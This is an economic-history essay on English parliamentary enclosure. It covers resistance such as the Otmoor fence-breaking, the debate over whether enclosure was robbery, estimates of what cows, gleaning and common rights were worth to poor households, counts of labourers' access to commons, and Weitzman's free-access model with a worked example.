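Opponents who could afford it sent Parliament counter-petitions. In 1767, after the House of Commons rejected a bill to enclose the common at Stanwell in Middlesex, a crowd of Stanwell farmers celebrated by walking down Pall Mall with cockades in their hats. The bill's promoters succeeded at their second attempt. Petitioners from farther away were less successful. In 1791 the House of Commons promised to hear the small owners of Holy Island, off Northumberland, then voted by 47 to 12 not to let their lawyers speak.

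Opposition to enclosure could be more effective before a bill existed. According to The Land Is Ours' *Custom, Community and Conflict in South Oxfordshire*, villagers there faced pressure to enclose for over half a century, and much of their effective resistance came before any formal step in Parliament. Resistance of this kind would not appear in a list of failed bills.

Once an Act had passed, people attacked the fences. The Economic History Society's *Reconsidering women's role in enclosure protest* describes protests ranging from crowds of thousands to a few people breaking fences by moonlight. At Haute Huntre Fen in Lincolnshire, protesters destroyed so many posts and rails that in 1770 the commissioners asked Parliament for permission to dig ditches instead. The authorities used troops at Maulden in Bedfordshire and at Wilbarston in Northamptonshire. In 1772 Sir William Meredith told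 the Commons that he had looked into a committee room and found one member, with a clerk's boy, considering a clause to make obstructing an enclosure a hanging offence.

The struggle over Otmoor, a marshy common near Oxford where seven villages grazed animals, lasted almost fifty years. Hammond and Hammond repeat a tradition that a lady once gave the villagers as much ground as she could ride round while a sheaf of oats burned, but commissioners could hardly accept this as legal title. Alexander Croke, a local landowner and lawyer, proposed enclosing the moor in 1787, and an Act followed in 1815.

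The trouble of 1830 began because the commissioners had given the River Ray a new channel, which flooded land that used to be dry. In June a group of farmers cut through its embankment. They were tried in July and acquitted, and the judge remarked that the commissioners had gone well beyond their powers in moving the river. Local people seem to have taken this to mean that the whole enclosure was void. On 6 September a crowd went round the moor pulling down fences.

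Brown's *The Last Phase of the Enclosure of Otmoor* reports that by January 1832 as many as 150 men, some with guns, were coming out on moonlit nights to cut hedges and fences. The magistrates swore in local special constables, but the constables sympathised with the fence-cutters. Soldiers came for a time, followed by police from London. A reward of £50 produced no informers, and nobody in the village of Charlton would give the police lodgings.

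Kirby, a protester whose colt had strayed on to Croke's land, complained that the owners would never let a court decide who had the right to the moor and only wanted to wear him out with legal costs. The magistrates' chairman suggested a trial on that question alone, but Kirby refused. In the summer of 1832 a jury found for Croke, and the magistrates took the verdict as confirming the owners' title.

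### Was it robbery?

Karl Marx called parliamentary enclosure a "form of robbery". Hammond and Hammond concluded that the poor had been sacrificed needlessly, though not always out of greed. In 1963, E. P. Thompson called it "a plain enough case of class robbery". Tate, however, found that commissioners had shown "almost an excessive regard for legality", and G. E. Mingay also stressed that the process was lawful. Heldring and colleagues report that most scholars now think there was little corruption.

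These findings are a better reply to Marx than to Thompson, who accepted that the rules were fair but objected that property owners had made them. Even an honest commissioner would give the land for a rented cottage's common right to the landlord, and would give nothing in return for a labourer's long habit of using the common. This would be legal, but the labourer's cow would have nowhere to graze. The historian Armstrong likewise argued in 1989 that an enclosure could respect every property right and still be inequitable.

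The charge of robbery mostly fails against the commissioners but is more plausible against Parliament, which decided what counted as property. The obvious defence is that any law must draw a line somewhere, and that paying people for customary uses they could not prove would have invited false claims and long delays.

Parliament did consider protecting more of the people who used the commons. In 1796 the Board of Agriculture, which favoured enclosure, drafted a general bill that would have given land for fuel to everyone who had been taking fuel from the common, whether or not they could prove a right. It would have made the other owners pay for fencing when a small owner could not. It would also have permanently set aside part of the waste for labourers' cottages and plots, so that later generations would have some land too. Two committees of MPs rewrote the draft. They limited the fuel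 land to people with a legal right, and then to those who had held it for ten years. They told small owners to mortgage their plots to pay for the fences, and they removed the land for labourers. Even this version failed, partly because parliamentary officials earned fees from every private Act and the Church wanted its bishops to keep a say over tithes.

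## How much was the commons worth to a poor household?

Few cottagers kept accounts, so historians have to work out from other evidence what a cow on the common or a stack of turf was worth. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, put prices on common rights and on what people took from the land. This work challenged the view, mainstream until about then, that common rights no longer mattered much to working people by the eighteenth century.

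### Pricing what nobody paid for

Humphries could value common rights by their rent where people rented them out, or by the price of what people took from the common where they sold it. When neither was possible, she used the market price of something similar. For instance, she could price furze that a family burned at home as the fuel the family would otherwise have had to buy.

Valuing what a household got from the common at market prices captures income that wage records miss, but those prices can misstate what the goods were worth to a particular family. A household with free turf may have burned more than it would have bought, in which case pricing all of it as bought fuel overstates the common's value. Market prices may understate the value of milk, because a family that could no longer get any had lost more than its price, and there were frequent complaints after enclosure that labourers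 could not get milk at all.

The cow was the most valuable item. Humphries collected estimates from the 1790s and early 1800s that valued a cow's yearly produce, including the milk, the calf and the manure, at about £7 to £10. That was around half a male farm labourer's yearly earnings.

She also found that women and children did most of the work on the commons. Few of them could have earned as much elsewhere. Women's earnings in Surrey, Kent, Essex and Hertfordshire averaged £5.20 in 1801–5, according to figures she cites. No single kind of gathering would have kept a woman busy all year, but she could combine several with childcare and with spinning or other work at home. When a family lost the common, it lost some of what its women and children had produced for themselves and came to depend more on wages, mostly the husband's.

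### A cow that does not calve gives no milk

A cow produces milk only after she has had a calf. Most eighteenth-century writers who estimated the profit from a cow assumed that she would calve every year. Tan (2002), in *‘The Bull is Half the Herd’*, adjusted nine of their estimates, including four that Humphries had used, to allow for years without a calf.

The nine estimates of a cow's yearly produce average about £9.30. Tan subtracted £3.75 in costs. Of this, £3.50 was for two and a half tons of hay to feed the cow through the winter. The other five shillings (£0.25) was the rent the owner of a common right could have got by letting it. That leaves £5.55 in a good year. In a barren year the costs were the same, but the cow produced almost nothing.

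| | Year with a calf | Year without a calf | Average, if two cows in three calve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, calf and manure | £9.30 | £0 | £6.23 |
| Winter hay | −£3.50 | −£3.50 | −£3.50 |
| Summer grazing | −£0.25 | −£0.25 | −£0.25 |
| Left over | £5.55 | −£3.75 | £2.48 |

Tan estimates that £2.48 was nearly seven weeks' wages for a labourer, or 14 percent of his yearly income. The calving rate explains only part of the gap between this figure and half. Her percentages imply a yearly wage of a little under £18. The full £9.30 is about half of that wage, and subtracting the cost of hay and grazing lowers the share to less than a third. Allowing for barren years then lowers it to 14 percent.

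The last step, which assumes that two in three cows calved each year, rests on thin evidence. Two Cheshire cheese-making farms in the 1750s and 1760s had calving rates of about 80 and 90 percent. Another farm, in the 1680s, got between four and seven calves a year from eight cows. Tan also uses figures from medieval English herds and from twentieth-century herds in Latin America, Nigeria and China, and she calls two in three a rule of thumb. If the rate were 80 percent, the average cow would have been worth about £3.70 a year, and at 90 percent about £4.60. A cottager's single cow probably calved less often than the cows in a specialist cheese farmer's herd, but nobody knows how much less often.

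The average of £2.48 may also be too high. Lord Winchilsea and Sir John Sinclair, who supplied two of the nine estimates, were campaigning for cottagers to have cows. Without one very high estimate from Buckinghamshire, the average would be £2.06. In the lowest estimate, from Welton, a cow was worth less than £1 a year. Still, a cow cost about £10, so £2.48 was a return of 25 percent a year. Few labourers who could find £10 can have had a better use for it.

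Hay for the cow cost about ten weeks' wages, and a labourer without a meadow had to buy it from a farmer, who might also be his employer. Humphries notes that farmers seemed reluctant to sell. Robert Barclay, a contemporary who thought they should, argued that a labourer who relied on a farmer for hay would "keep more closely by his work". If he was right, the cow still gave the family milk but did less to help the labourer refuse a bad wage.

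### The village bull

Arthur Young, the writer on farming, was puzzled to find people who still had land after enclosure but no longer kept cows. At Baldon in Oxfordshire, many cottagers with two, three or four acres had kept their land but stopped keeping cows. Tan thinks they stopped because they had lost the use of the village bull.

Hardly any small cow-keepers owned a bull. Tan looked at 1,523 probate inventories, which list the belongings of people who had died. Of the 867 that included cows, about 90 percent listed no bull. Most bull owners were well off. One bull could serve about twenty cows, so keeping one for a cow or two made no sense, and cow owners without a bull had to depend on a neighbour who had one.

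Open-field villages made a richer landholder provide a bull for everybody. In 1740 a manor jury fined Robert Ekins 13s. 4d. for failing to put a bull and a boar on the common, a duty that came with his land. At Raunds in Northamptonshire, a man got into trouble for charging for a bull he was supposed to provide free. Some villages appointed officers to choose the animal, which took skill, since one bad bull could make two herds miscarry. The bull ran with the cows from May to July, so a cow that failed to conceive, or lost her calf early, had another chance a few weeks later. Tan estimates that in 1750 the bull's owner bore the full cost of about seven shillings per cow per year.

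After enclosure, someone with one cow usually had to hire a bull. The fee ranged from a shilling, where a landlord was generous, to a guinea (21 shillings) in Northumberland and Lancashire. Tan calculates that a competitive price in 1800 would have been 10s. 10d. The fee covered one visit, and the owner had to guess which day the cow was in heat. If the guess was wrong, or the cow miscarried, the owner had to pay again or go without milk. On her assumptions, only half of the cows would calve after a single hire, and the average income from a cow would fall from £2.48 to £1.17. Hiring the bull six times would restore the calving rate to its level on the common, but it would cost £3.24 and eliminate the profit almost everywhere.

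Even £1.17 may be too high. Half of £9.30, minus the land rents and the bull's fee that Tan lists, is only about £0.65, so the published average appears to leave out the fee.

Some evidence from Cheshire fits her explanation. When part of the common at Aston-by-Budworth was enclosed, the landlord, Sir Peter Warburton, set aside a pasture with a bull on it, where tenants could graze a cow from May to November for £1. Afterwards, 21 of Aston's cow-keepers had three cows or fewer. In neighbouring Crowley, which had no such arrangement, only three farmers had herds that small. When more of Aston's common was enclosed in 1765, the number of small herds there fell to six, so grazing mattered as well as the bull.

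The need for a bull is a less convincing explanation for why larger owners sold their cows. At Barton Mills in Suffolk, people who received 20 to 25 acres of good land sold herds of seven to ten cows, though two or three of them together could have kept a bull. Young published that example in 1804, when war with France had made corn expensive, and the owners may have preferred to plough their land. But for someone with one cow and three acres, having to hire a bull made an uncertain income much worse.

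### How much land would have made up for the loss?

Some commoners owned land before and after enclosure and could gain from a rise in its value. Tan asks how much land they would have needed for this gain to offset what they lost on their cows. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, enclosure raised the rent of an acre by about £0.39 a year. If an owner kept a cow but had to hire a bull, the cow's yearly worth fell from £2.48 to £1.17, a loss of £1.31, and the owner needed 3.38 acres per cow to make up for it. An owner who gave up a cow lost the full £2.48 and needed 6.39 acres.

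The amount of land a commoner needed to compensate for giving up a cow depended heavily on the soil. Using another set of figures, for farm profits, Tan finds that it took about 5 acres on heavy ploughland and about 25 on light ploughland, where enclosure raised profits by only two shillings an acre. In the pasture districts she looked at, profits did not rise at all, so no amount of land would have been enough.

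Most people who received land in exchange for a common right got at most two or three acres, and more often less than one. Tan concludes that the great majority of those who lost their cows were worse off, including many who had received land.

Her comparison slightly undervalues these small awards. The 6.39-acre figure applies to land the owner already had, where only the rise in rent counts as a gain. A plot given in exchange for a cottage right was new to its owner, so all of its rent was a gain. Enclosed pasture let for nearly 25 shillings an acre, so two acres would have brought in £2.48, the same as the cow had been worth. But the owner first had to pay for the enclosure, which at Turner's estimate of £12 an acre cost £24 for two acres, or almost ten years of that rent. An owner with three acres and some savings might therefore have eventually come out roughly even. An owner with half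 an acre could not have done so, and a tenant whose landlord received the plot got nothing to make up for the loss.

### Gleaning and the law

Households could glean without owning a cow or living in a cottage that carried common rights. King (2006), in *Gleaners, farmers and the failure of legal sanctions in England 1750–1850*, finds that the corn they gathered after harvest sometimes made up more than a tenth of a labouring family's yearly income. Gleaning mattered most in East Anglia, where farmers grew a lot of grain and women were losing other work, especially spinning.

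A contemporary calculation gives a similar figure. *An estimate relating to gleaning*, an anonymous printed sheet, describes a Cambridgeshire parish where forty families gleaned about 400 bushels from 880 acres in 1787. The grain was worth £80 at four shillings a bushel, or perhaps £100 with the straw and a slightly better price. Each family got about ten bushels, worth £2 to £2.50. A few weeks' gleaning thus brought in about as much as Tan reckons a family made from keeping a cow for a year, without the risk of losing £10. Humphries cites evidence that a hard-working family could glean enough for its bread through the winter.

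Despite its value, gleaning was not a common right. Gleaners usually had no claim to the land, and they might work in common or enclosed fields. Farmers began to challenge the practice in court in the 1780s, and the best-known case came from Timworth, a Suffolk village of about 150 people. James Steel, a farmer, sued Mary Houghton and her husband for trespass because she had gathered barley from his field.

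The Houghtons replied that they were poor and legally settled in Timworth, which made the parish responsible for their poor relief. They added that Mary had entered the field only after Steel had carried his crop away. Steel's lawyers accepted all this for the sake of argument but said it was no defence.

In *Steel against Houghton et Uxor* (1788), the Court of Common Pleas held that nobody, including poor parishioners, had a right to glean at common law, the law that applied across the whole country. Lord Loughborough reasoned that property meant exclusive enjoyment, and that the farmer alone had cultivated the field. He added that gleaning customs varied from district to district and that some places had none. Henry Gould, the only judge who sided with the gleaners, answered that local rules about how people gleaned did not disprove a general right to do it.

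Loughborough also argued that gleaning hurt the poor. He said it reduced farmers' profits and left them less to pay towards poor relief, so people who gleaned in autumn might "starve in the spring". The Cambridgeshire estimate makes this hard to believe. The gleanings there were worth about two shillings an acre, and some of that grain would otherwise have rotted or gone to the sheep.

*Legal Change, Customary Right, and Social Conflict in Late Eighteenth-Century England* (King, 1992) cites a local newspaper report that Steel had wanted to stop only the gleaning of barley and other soft corn. Barley lay cut in the field longer than wheat, which may have made it easier to steal, and local farmers wanted the stubble for their sheep. The case left the Houghtons with a bill of £35, about two years' wages for a labourer, on top of their own lawyers' fees, though sympathisers may have paid some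 of it.

Legal handbooks cited the judgment for more than a century, but it did not end gleaning. Gleaners defended the custom together, and King finds that gleaning became more prominent in accounts of women's work in East Anglia in the early nineteenth century. Enclosure ended gleaning where owners turned cornfields into pasture, as many did in the Midlands, but people could still glean a hedged cornfield if the farmer let them in. Adding the full value of gleaning to every family's losses from enclosure would therefore overstate the losses of families who could still glean.

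### What a yearly average leaves out

A pound's worth of food mattered more to a labourer in some months than in others. Gleaned corn came in at the end of the harvest, just before farm work grew scarce, and could be stored. The clergyman Henry Homer, whom Humphries quotes, called gleaning a "special boon" because the amount did not depend on how good the harvest was. Ten bushels were worth £2 at four shillings each. If a bad harvest doubled the price, they were worth £4, while a labourer's wages bought half as much bread.

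Milk came at a less convenient time, because most cows calved in March or April and gave milk for eight or nine months, so many were dry by the new year. The petitioners at Raunds who said that their cows fed their families in the depth of winter may have had cows that calved late or a store of butter and cheese, or they may have exaggerated.

The averages also don't reflect who did the work. A mother with a baby could milk a cow or gather furze near home when no farmer would have hired her, and a child of seven could glean. Humphries's prices and Tan's budget include no charge for this labour. That is reasonable if the family had no other use for the labour, but some critics of the commons thought there was one. Plymley, who reported on farming in Shropshire, complained that a common gave labourers "a sort of independence", and that a daughter stayed at home to milk a half-starved cow when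 she could have been a useful servant.

Paid work for women was often seasonal. Among a group of Lincolnshire families in 1868, women's harvest wages made up about 7 percent of yearly income, or 12 to 14 percent with spring work included. Gleaning could bring in a similar share where King found it most valuable. If the husband was sick or unemployed, this might be the household's only income that did not depend on him working.

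A cow could help a family through such a period, but it could also fail at the same time. The £2.48 a year is an average. On Tan's figures, a household with one cow made £5.55 in two years out of three and lost £3.75 in the third. If each year's result was independent, the chance of a loss in both of two consecutive years was one in nine. A farmer with twenty cows could expect most of them to calve every year. Some later dairy contracts excused the person renting a herd from paying for barren cows, but a cottager who owned a cow had no such protection. If the cow died, replacing it cost about £10, more than half a year's wages.

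## How many labourers could use the commons before enclosure?

A cow grazed on the common was worth perhaps seven weeks' wages a year to a labourer's family, but only families with access to grazing could keep one. If most farm labourers had no access to the commons by 1750, they already depended on wages, and parliamentary enclosure did not cause that dependence. Shaw-Taylor notes that historians had often assumed that nearly all villagers, or at least nearly all labourers, had common rights, and that nobody had adequately tested the assumption.

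### Ten villages in the Midlands

Shaw-Taylor examined how many labourers could use the commons in *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001), using ten settlements in the south and east Midlands. He listed the owners of common-field land and common-right cottages, then traced their tenants, since whoever rented a cottage could normally use its grazing. He also identified what the owners and tenants did for a living.

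At Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire, 53 dwellings carried common rights in 1798, and each allowed its holder to graze two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Labourers made up 64 percent of the village's adult men, but they owned only 2 to 3 percent of these dwellings (one or perhaps two houses) and were 13 to 18 percent of the tenants. Farmers held 69 percent of the tenancies, and craftsmen, traders and others held the rest. Shaw-Taylor found only one labourer with any land, a quarter of an acre that came with no grazing because it lay outside the common fields. More than 80 percent of labouring households had no common-right cottage.

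Some farmers rented two or three of these cottages, and at least one had five. Five cottages carried the right to graze ten cows, on top of the number allowed for the farmer's own land.

The other villages gave similar results. Shaw-Taylor concluded that most labourers there had no common rights before enclosure, so enclosure could not have turned them into a class that lived by wages. In a summary published in 2025, he estimated that 85 percent of farm labourers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century. He accepts that enclosure was devastating for some of the poor, and his estimate implies that about one labourer in seven still had access.

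His count supports the 85 percent figure only if labourers in the ten villages, all in one part of England, were typical of labourers in general, and if those without a common-right cottage had no access to the common at all. Such labourers might still have cut furze there without anyone objecting.

A list of tenants may miss some labourers who used the commons. A farmer who rented five cottages with common rights could live in only one, and labourers probably lived in some of the others while the farmer kept the grazing, as happened at Laxton. If he let one of these families keep a cow on his stint, for a rent or as part of their wages, the list would not show it. A list for a single year also does not show how many labourers got a cottage with rights later in life, as Hammond and Hammond thought a thrifty farm servant could. But labourers in Weston Turville held so few of these cottages,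 perhaps seven to ten, that most can never have had one.

### What contemporaries said about labourers' cows

Historians who believed that labourers often kept cows had relied heavily on writers of the time. In a second 2001 article, Shaw-Taylor reconsidered what these writers wrote between about 1760 and 1810 and argued that their accounts did not show that labourers commonly kept cows by common right.

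One problem is that writers used "cottager" in different senses. In *Commoners* (1993), the historian Neeson avoids using the word for everyone who used the commons, because it had a narrow meaning in the law of common rights and many commoners were not cottagers in that sense. Other writers used it loosely for the rural poor, so a "cottager's cow" might belong to a labourer, a village carpenter or a man with six acres. The cow might also graze on a field rented from a landlord, in which case it is no evidence about the commons.

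Travellers' stories are hard to use for the same reason. John Byng, who toured England in the 1780s and 1790s and disliked enclosure, met an old woman in Derbyshire in 1789. She told him that she had rented a cottage with a garden and beehives for 50 shillings a year, and that enclosure had taken it. She had also lost her share in a flock of sheep, the grazing for her geese and her free fuel. She was now paying £9 10s. a year for another cottage, which had no land to cultivate. This rent was about half a labourer's yearly wages, so either her household had some other income or she was in serious trouble. Her story is good evidence that enclosure could ruin a poor household, but it doesn't show how many of her neighbours had sheep on the common.

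### Neeson's Northamptonshire

In her study of Northamptonshire from 1700 to 1820, Neeson found a much larger population of commoners. Everyone who occupied land in the open fields, however little, shared the grazing, and so did many cottagers. Even people without land found pasture and fuel in forests, fens and other places with large wastes or well-defended customs. She thought common right affected how far small landholders, rural craftsmen and landless labourers depended on wages and markets.

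She also argued that villages did not need a great heath or marsh to support this way of living. Two of her examples, West Haddon and Burton Latimer, were ordinary Midland open-field parishes. Burton Latimer covered about 2,500 acres when it was enclosed in 1803. According to the local history site burtonlatimer.info, nearly a quarter of this was common or wold (open upland grazing), which would be around 600 acres.

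Neeson used land tax records to trace what happened to commoners at enclosure. Her thesis, *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, found that in many parishes two-thirds of commoners sold some or all of their land or gave up their rented holdings. In neighbouring parishes that still had open fields, only half as many did so over the same period. Some people sell up or move away in any village, but if the neighbouring parishes are a fair guide, about a third of the commoners in the enclosed parishes gave up land they would otherwise have kept.

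Historians disagreed about whether such sales reduced the number of small owners or only replaced one set with another. Turner found a rapid turnover of owners in Buckinghamshire. J. M. Martin also found turnover in Warwickshire, but he found that there were fewer small owners after enclosure and that more children died. Neeson's results were closer to Martin's, with high turnover at enclosure but also a sharp reduction in the size of people's original holdings and an absolute fall in the number of small owners and tenants. *Enclosure stories* (McDonagh and Daniels, 2012) reports her estimate that 49 percent of Northamptonshire landholders lost their land at enclosure. Newcomers replaced some of them, so the total number of landholders need not have fallen by half.

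The land tax is an imperfect source for this. The historian K. D. M. Snell criticised its arbitrary categories for small owners and its inaccurate acreages. But Neeson's comparison with open parishes is a reasonable safeguard, since faults in the tax records should have affected both groups of parishes. *Neeson's commoners* (History of Public Space, 2019), an admiring rereading of Neeson's book, describes it as a polemic against historians who had believed what supporters of enclosure wrote.

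### Are they counting the same people?

Neeson's and Shaw-Taylor's findings mostly don't conflict, because Neeson's figures for losses cover people who owned or rented land, while Shaw-Taylor's cover farm labourers, very few of whom did. Enclosure could drive out half the smallholders in a village without taking grazing from most of its labourers, who had none.

The two groups overlapped. A man with three acres of strips might work for a farmer at harvest, and a weaver or a blacksmith might keep a cow. Shaw-Taylor found that craftsmen and traders were more likely than labourers to have common-right cottages, though most people in both groups had none. According to The Land, Neeson suggests that the smallest commoners, particularly landless people and part-time farmers, "were being defined out of the equation".

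If labourers were 64 percent of the men at Weston Turville and over 80 percent of their households had no common-right cottage, then roughly half of the men in the village were labourers without one. That is a very large group, whatever its members were called. Occupational labels do limit what any such count can show about landlessness, since villagers may have called a man a labourer because he had no land. A man with a few strips and a cow who also worked for wages might appear in the records as something else.

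The smallholders may matter to the argument about enclosure and wage dependence out of proportion to their numbers. They got part of their living from sources other than wages, and many lost those sources. Parliamentary enclosure could therefore have increased the number of people who lived by wages, even if it changed little for those who already did.

### How much land was open to people without property?

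According to Clark and Clark's sample of charity land, 27 percent of England was common in 1600, but most of this was stinted, which shut out people without a formal property right. The waste that the landless poor could use made up only 4 percent of all land, and most of it had little value. Clark and Clark conclude that private property was already the norm.

On these figures, only about a seventh of the common land in 1600 was of any use to someone without property. This fits Shaw-Taylor's result well, although the evidence is quite different. The figures also make it harder to argue that labourers had plenty of access in 1600 and lost it over the next two centuries.

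The 4 percent figure is less reliable than the 27 percent, because donors' preference for land that brought in rent would distort a count of poor heath and moor the most. The Foundation for Common Land's *Origins of Common Land* estimates that about 10 percent of all land was waste subject to common rights in the middle of the eighteenth century. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because some of that waste was stinted and so closed to the landless.

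Four percent of England is about 1.3 million acres, more than all the common land that survives today. Land with a low value per acre could still be useful to the poor. A heath that would hardly feed a sheep might grow enough furze to heat a cottage through the winter. The waste was also very unevenly spread, so despite the national average of 4 percent, one village could have almost none and the next a thousand acres.

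### Fuel, and use without a right

Grazing rights are weak evidence of who gathered fuel. Shaw-Taylor's figures are therefore compatible with Healey's view that most people in places with commons had some form of access, while the best grazing was restricted. For example, if nine out of ten labourers had no cow on a common, all ten could still have cut turf there.

*The Labourer and the Land*, a study of enclosure in Worcestershire, cites the historian Sara Birtles, who describes people claiming a right to use the common because they had done so for twenty years without challenge. These claims were hard to prove and could easily be curtailed.

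E. P. Thompson thought that many labourers had only limited access to common land, on wastes and the edges of fields. He believed farmers tolerated this because they wanted workers nearby at harvest, and because a family that raised some of its own food cost less in poor relief. If so, these labourers did use the land, but farmers could stop them when the arrangement no longer suited. A labourer who relied on a farmer to let him gather fuel could not safely quarrel with him about wages.

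Historians mostly learn about this kind of use when somebody tried to stop it. In 1754 the manor court at Hanley William in Worcestershire set a fine of ten shillings, more than a week's wages, for anyone without land who turned cattle or pigs on to the common fields. The order confirms that landless people there had no right to graze animals, and suggests that some had been doing so anyway, since the court would otherwise have had little reason to forbid it.

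The same court was much less strict about people who took pieces of the common. From the 1730s landowners, yeomen and cottagers fenced off plots on Broad Heath, some with new cottages, and the court asked yeomen and cottagers only for a payment to acknowledge the lord's rights. Between 1801 and 1839 the common shrank from 104 acres to 53. Most of those who encroached after 1801 were carpenters, thatchers and blacksmiths from local families, who grew vegetables on the land. This supports the view that craftsmen benefited more from the commons than labourers did.

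Labourers did live on the waste at Inkberrow, also in Worcestershire. When the parish was enclosed in 1814, its Ridgeway common had only 60 acres left, with a large population of squatters and other cottagers. They appeared in no register of common rights, but they used the common every day because their houses stood on it. The parish was extremely poor and had struggled for decades to support its paupers. Sixty acres shared among so many households can't have provided much of a fallback.

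Protest is another possible sign that labourers had used the commons. A minute book kept at Walgrave in Northamptonshire between 1819 and 1834, by an association for prosecuting criminals, records people stealing wood from hedges and throwing down walls. It includes the comment that "the feeling of the working men against the inclosures is very bitter". Neeson used this as evidence of hostility among labourers, who would have had little reason for it if they had lost nothing by enclosure. But they may have been angry about lost paths, expensive fuel or low wages, so the comment doesn't show that they had once kept cows.

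A lack of protest is no easier to interpret. Labourers at Tysoe in Warwickshire expected to get work planting hedges and digging ditches, so they did not protest. The larger owners then brought in gangs from outside to do the work.

### Fen, forest and upland

All ten of Shaw-Taylor's villages were in the south and east Midlands, where farmers had ploughed most of the good land. Labourers probably had better access where the waste was larger. At Otmoor near Oxford, where no stint limited the number of animals, one contemporary reported that a cottager could sometimes make £20 a year from geese, compared with the £18 or so a year that a labourer earned on seven shillings a week. Geese also needed much less capital than a cow, and their owner did not have to buy winter hay.

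There were certainly more ways to live off the Lincolnshire fens than off wheat stubble. People without enough land to keep animals through the winter could fish and catch wildfowl when the commons flooded. A 1646 pamphlet against draining the fens claimed that they supported "many thousand cottagers" who would otherwise have to beg, though the writer was campaigning and may have inflated the number.

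Labourers were not always the main users of large commons, though. Thompson studied the armed gangs who defended customary rights in Windsor Forest in the early eighteenth century, and most of the men he could identify were farmers and tradesmen. Labourers seem to have played a smaller part.

Labourers also sometimes kept using a common after its legal enclosure. Neeson found that part of the old economy survived in some enclosed forest and fen parishes because nearby pastures were still open. In one Surrey village, poor people went on using a common informally for about forty years after its enclosure in 1861, until builders took the land. Historians who assume that every enclosure ended all use at once will overstate the loss in places like these.

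Applying the 85 percent figure to the fens or the northern hills would therefore be unwise without separate evidence. But the example of Otmoor's geese is also a poor guide to Buckinghamshire, and much of the parliamentary enclosure that historians argue about took place in Midland villages like those Shaw-Taylor studied.

### Had labourers already lost their access?

Labourers who had no common rights in 1798 may have had grandparents who did. Manor courts were restricting cottagers' grazing long before 1750, in addition to any rights lost to earlier enclosure. In 1542 the court at Great Horwood in Buckinghamshire limited cottagers to two cattle, a mare and a calf. Healey suggests that cottagers may have been gradually "stinted out" of their rights, though he adds that many manors may already have excluded them.

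The limit at Great Horwood was similar to a cottage's allowance at Weston Turville 250 years later. Two villages are weak evidence, but the cottage stint may have survived while farmers acquired the cottages. History of Public Space's *common land and common misconceptions* (2018) makes a similar point about the period after 1750. It argues that common rights had already become commercial, partly through commoners' own dealings, and so rejects the idea that a landless peasantry was suddenly turned out.

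Population growth would have had the same effect even without sales. A new cottage usually had no common right, so the number of cottages with rights was roughly fixed. England's population more than doubled between the 1520s and 1650. If the number of households grew at the same rate, the share living in common-right cottages would have fallen by more than half, even if nobody lost a right.

Shaw-Taylor allows that more labourers may have had common rights at earlier dates, but finds no positive evidence for it. The population argument gives a reason to expect it but does not show that it happened. To settle the matter, historians would have to match cottages to tenants, and tenants to occupations, for villages in 1600, as Shaw-Taylor did for 1798. They can do this for grazing rights wherever the necessary lists survive. They are much less likely to be able to count the people who cut turf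 or gathered furze without a right, because manor courts had no reason to record the people they left alone.

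## Why can losing a fallback lower wages while output rises?

Labourers with no rights on a common could still lose from its enclosure if it lowered their wages. Some advocates of enclosure wanted it partly for its effect on labourers. In his 1794 report on Shropshire for the Board of Agriculture, *General view of the agriculture of the county of Salop*, John Bishton expected enclosure to make labourers work more regularly and to keep the poor more subordinate. Plymley's later complaint about independent labourers in the same county was similar.

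It is less clear that landowners enclosed for this reason. The economists Cohen and Weitzman (1975), who modelled enclosure, thought the main motive was profit from higher rents. Their fullest example is Cotesbach in Leicestershire, one of the places where crowds gathered in 1607. John Quarles, a London merchant, took possession of the manor in about 1601 and twice offered the tenants new leases at higher rents. They refused, so he prepared to enclose the fields, and they petitioned James I. The three commissioners who investigated, all local landowners who had recently enclosed their own estates, sided with Quarles. Some tenants stayed and paid about double, while others left. Four years later Quarles had to appear before another commission because the number of peasant households on the manor had halved.

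Quarles could have done all this without caring about the price of labour. A landlord who wanted cheap labour would have gained little by enclosing a single parish, because he would have paid for the lawyers and fences himself while every employer in the district benefited from the lower wage. The tenant farmers, who hired the labourers, had more reason to care about discipline. Bishton's and Plymley's remarks therefore look more like an extra argument for something landowners already wanted. But they suggest that people who knew the countryside thought a common made labourers harder to hire.

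### Average and marginal product

Martin Weitzman published the basic theory in 1974, and he and Cohen applied it to England the following year. It starts with land that anyone may work, where workers share the output equally and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Suppose ten people produce 100 bushels and eleven produce 105. The eleventh person adds only 5 bushels but receives about 9.5. The difference comes from the other ten, whose shares fall from 10 bushels each to about 9.5.

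Under free access, people keep arriving until the average product of the land falls to what they could earn elsewhere. A private owner compares the wage with what each extra worker adds, called the marginal product, and stops hiring when the two are equal. If L workers produce F(L) and the wage elsewhere is w, the two rules are:

- Free access: F(L)/L = w
- Private ownership: F′(L) = w, where F′(L) is the marginal product

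When each extra worker adds less than the one before, the marginal product is below the average product. At any given wage, a private owner therefore employs fewer people than would work the land if it were open to all. The owner also keeps the difference between the average product and the wage as rent, which under free access went to the workers.

People no longer wanted on the land have to look for work elsewhere, and their arrival lowers wages there. *The distributive impact of privatization*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, uses a diagram to show that both the wage and the number of workers on the land must fall if labour is scarce enough for wages to depend on demand. It quotes Weitzman's conclusion that workers without property may have good reason to oppose efficient reforms "unless they get a specific kickback in one form or another".

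### An example with 100 workers

In this invented example, prices are fixed and 100 workers can work either on the land or in a town. If L of them work on the land, they produce L(20 − 0.1L) in total, so the average product is 20 − 0.1L and the marginal product is 20 − 0.2L. The town wage is 2 + 0.1L. It rises as more people work on the land because town employers then have fewer workers to choose from.

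Under free access, workers move until 20 − 0.1L = 2 + 0.1L, so L = 90 and everyone earns 11. Under private ownership, the owners hire until 20 − 0.2L = 2 + 0.1L, so L = 60 and the wage is 8.

| | Free access | Private ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on the land | 90 | 60 |
| Workers in the town | 10 | 40 |
| Earnings per worker | 11 | 8 |
| Output of the land | 990 | 840 |
| Output of the town | 115 | 400 |
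| **Total output** | **1,105** | **1,240** |
| Workers' income | 1,100 | 800 |
| Landowners' rent | 0 | 360 |
| Town employers' profit | 5 | 80 |

Total output rises because the open land was overcrowded. The ninetieth worker there added only 2, but would have added about 11 in the town. Moving 30 people to the town raises total output by 135, or 12 percent. But workers' income falls from 1,100 to 800, while the owners' income from land and town together rises from 5 to 440.

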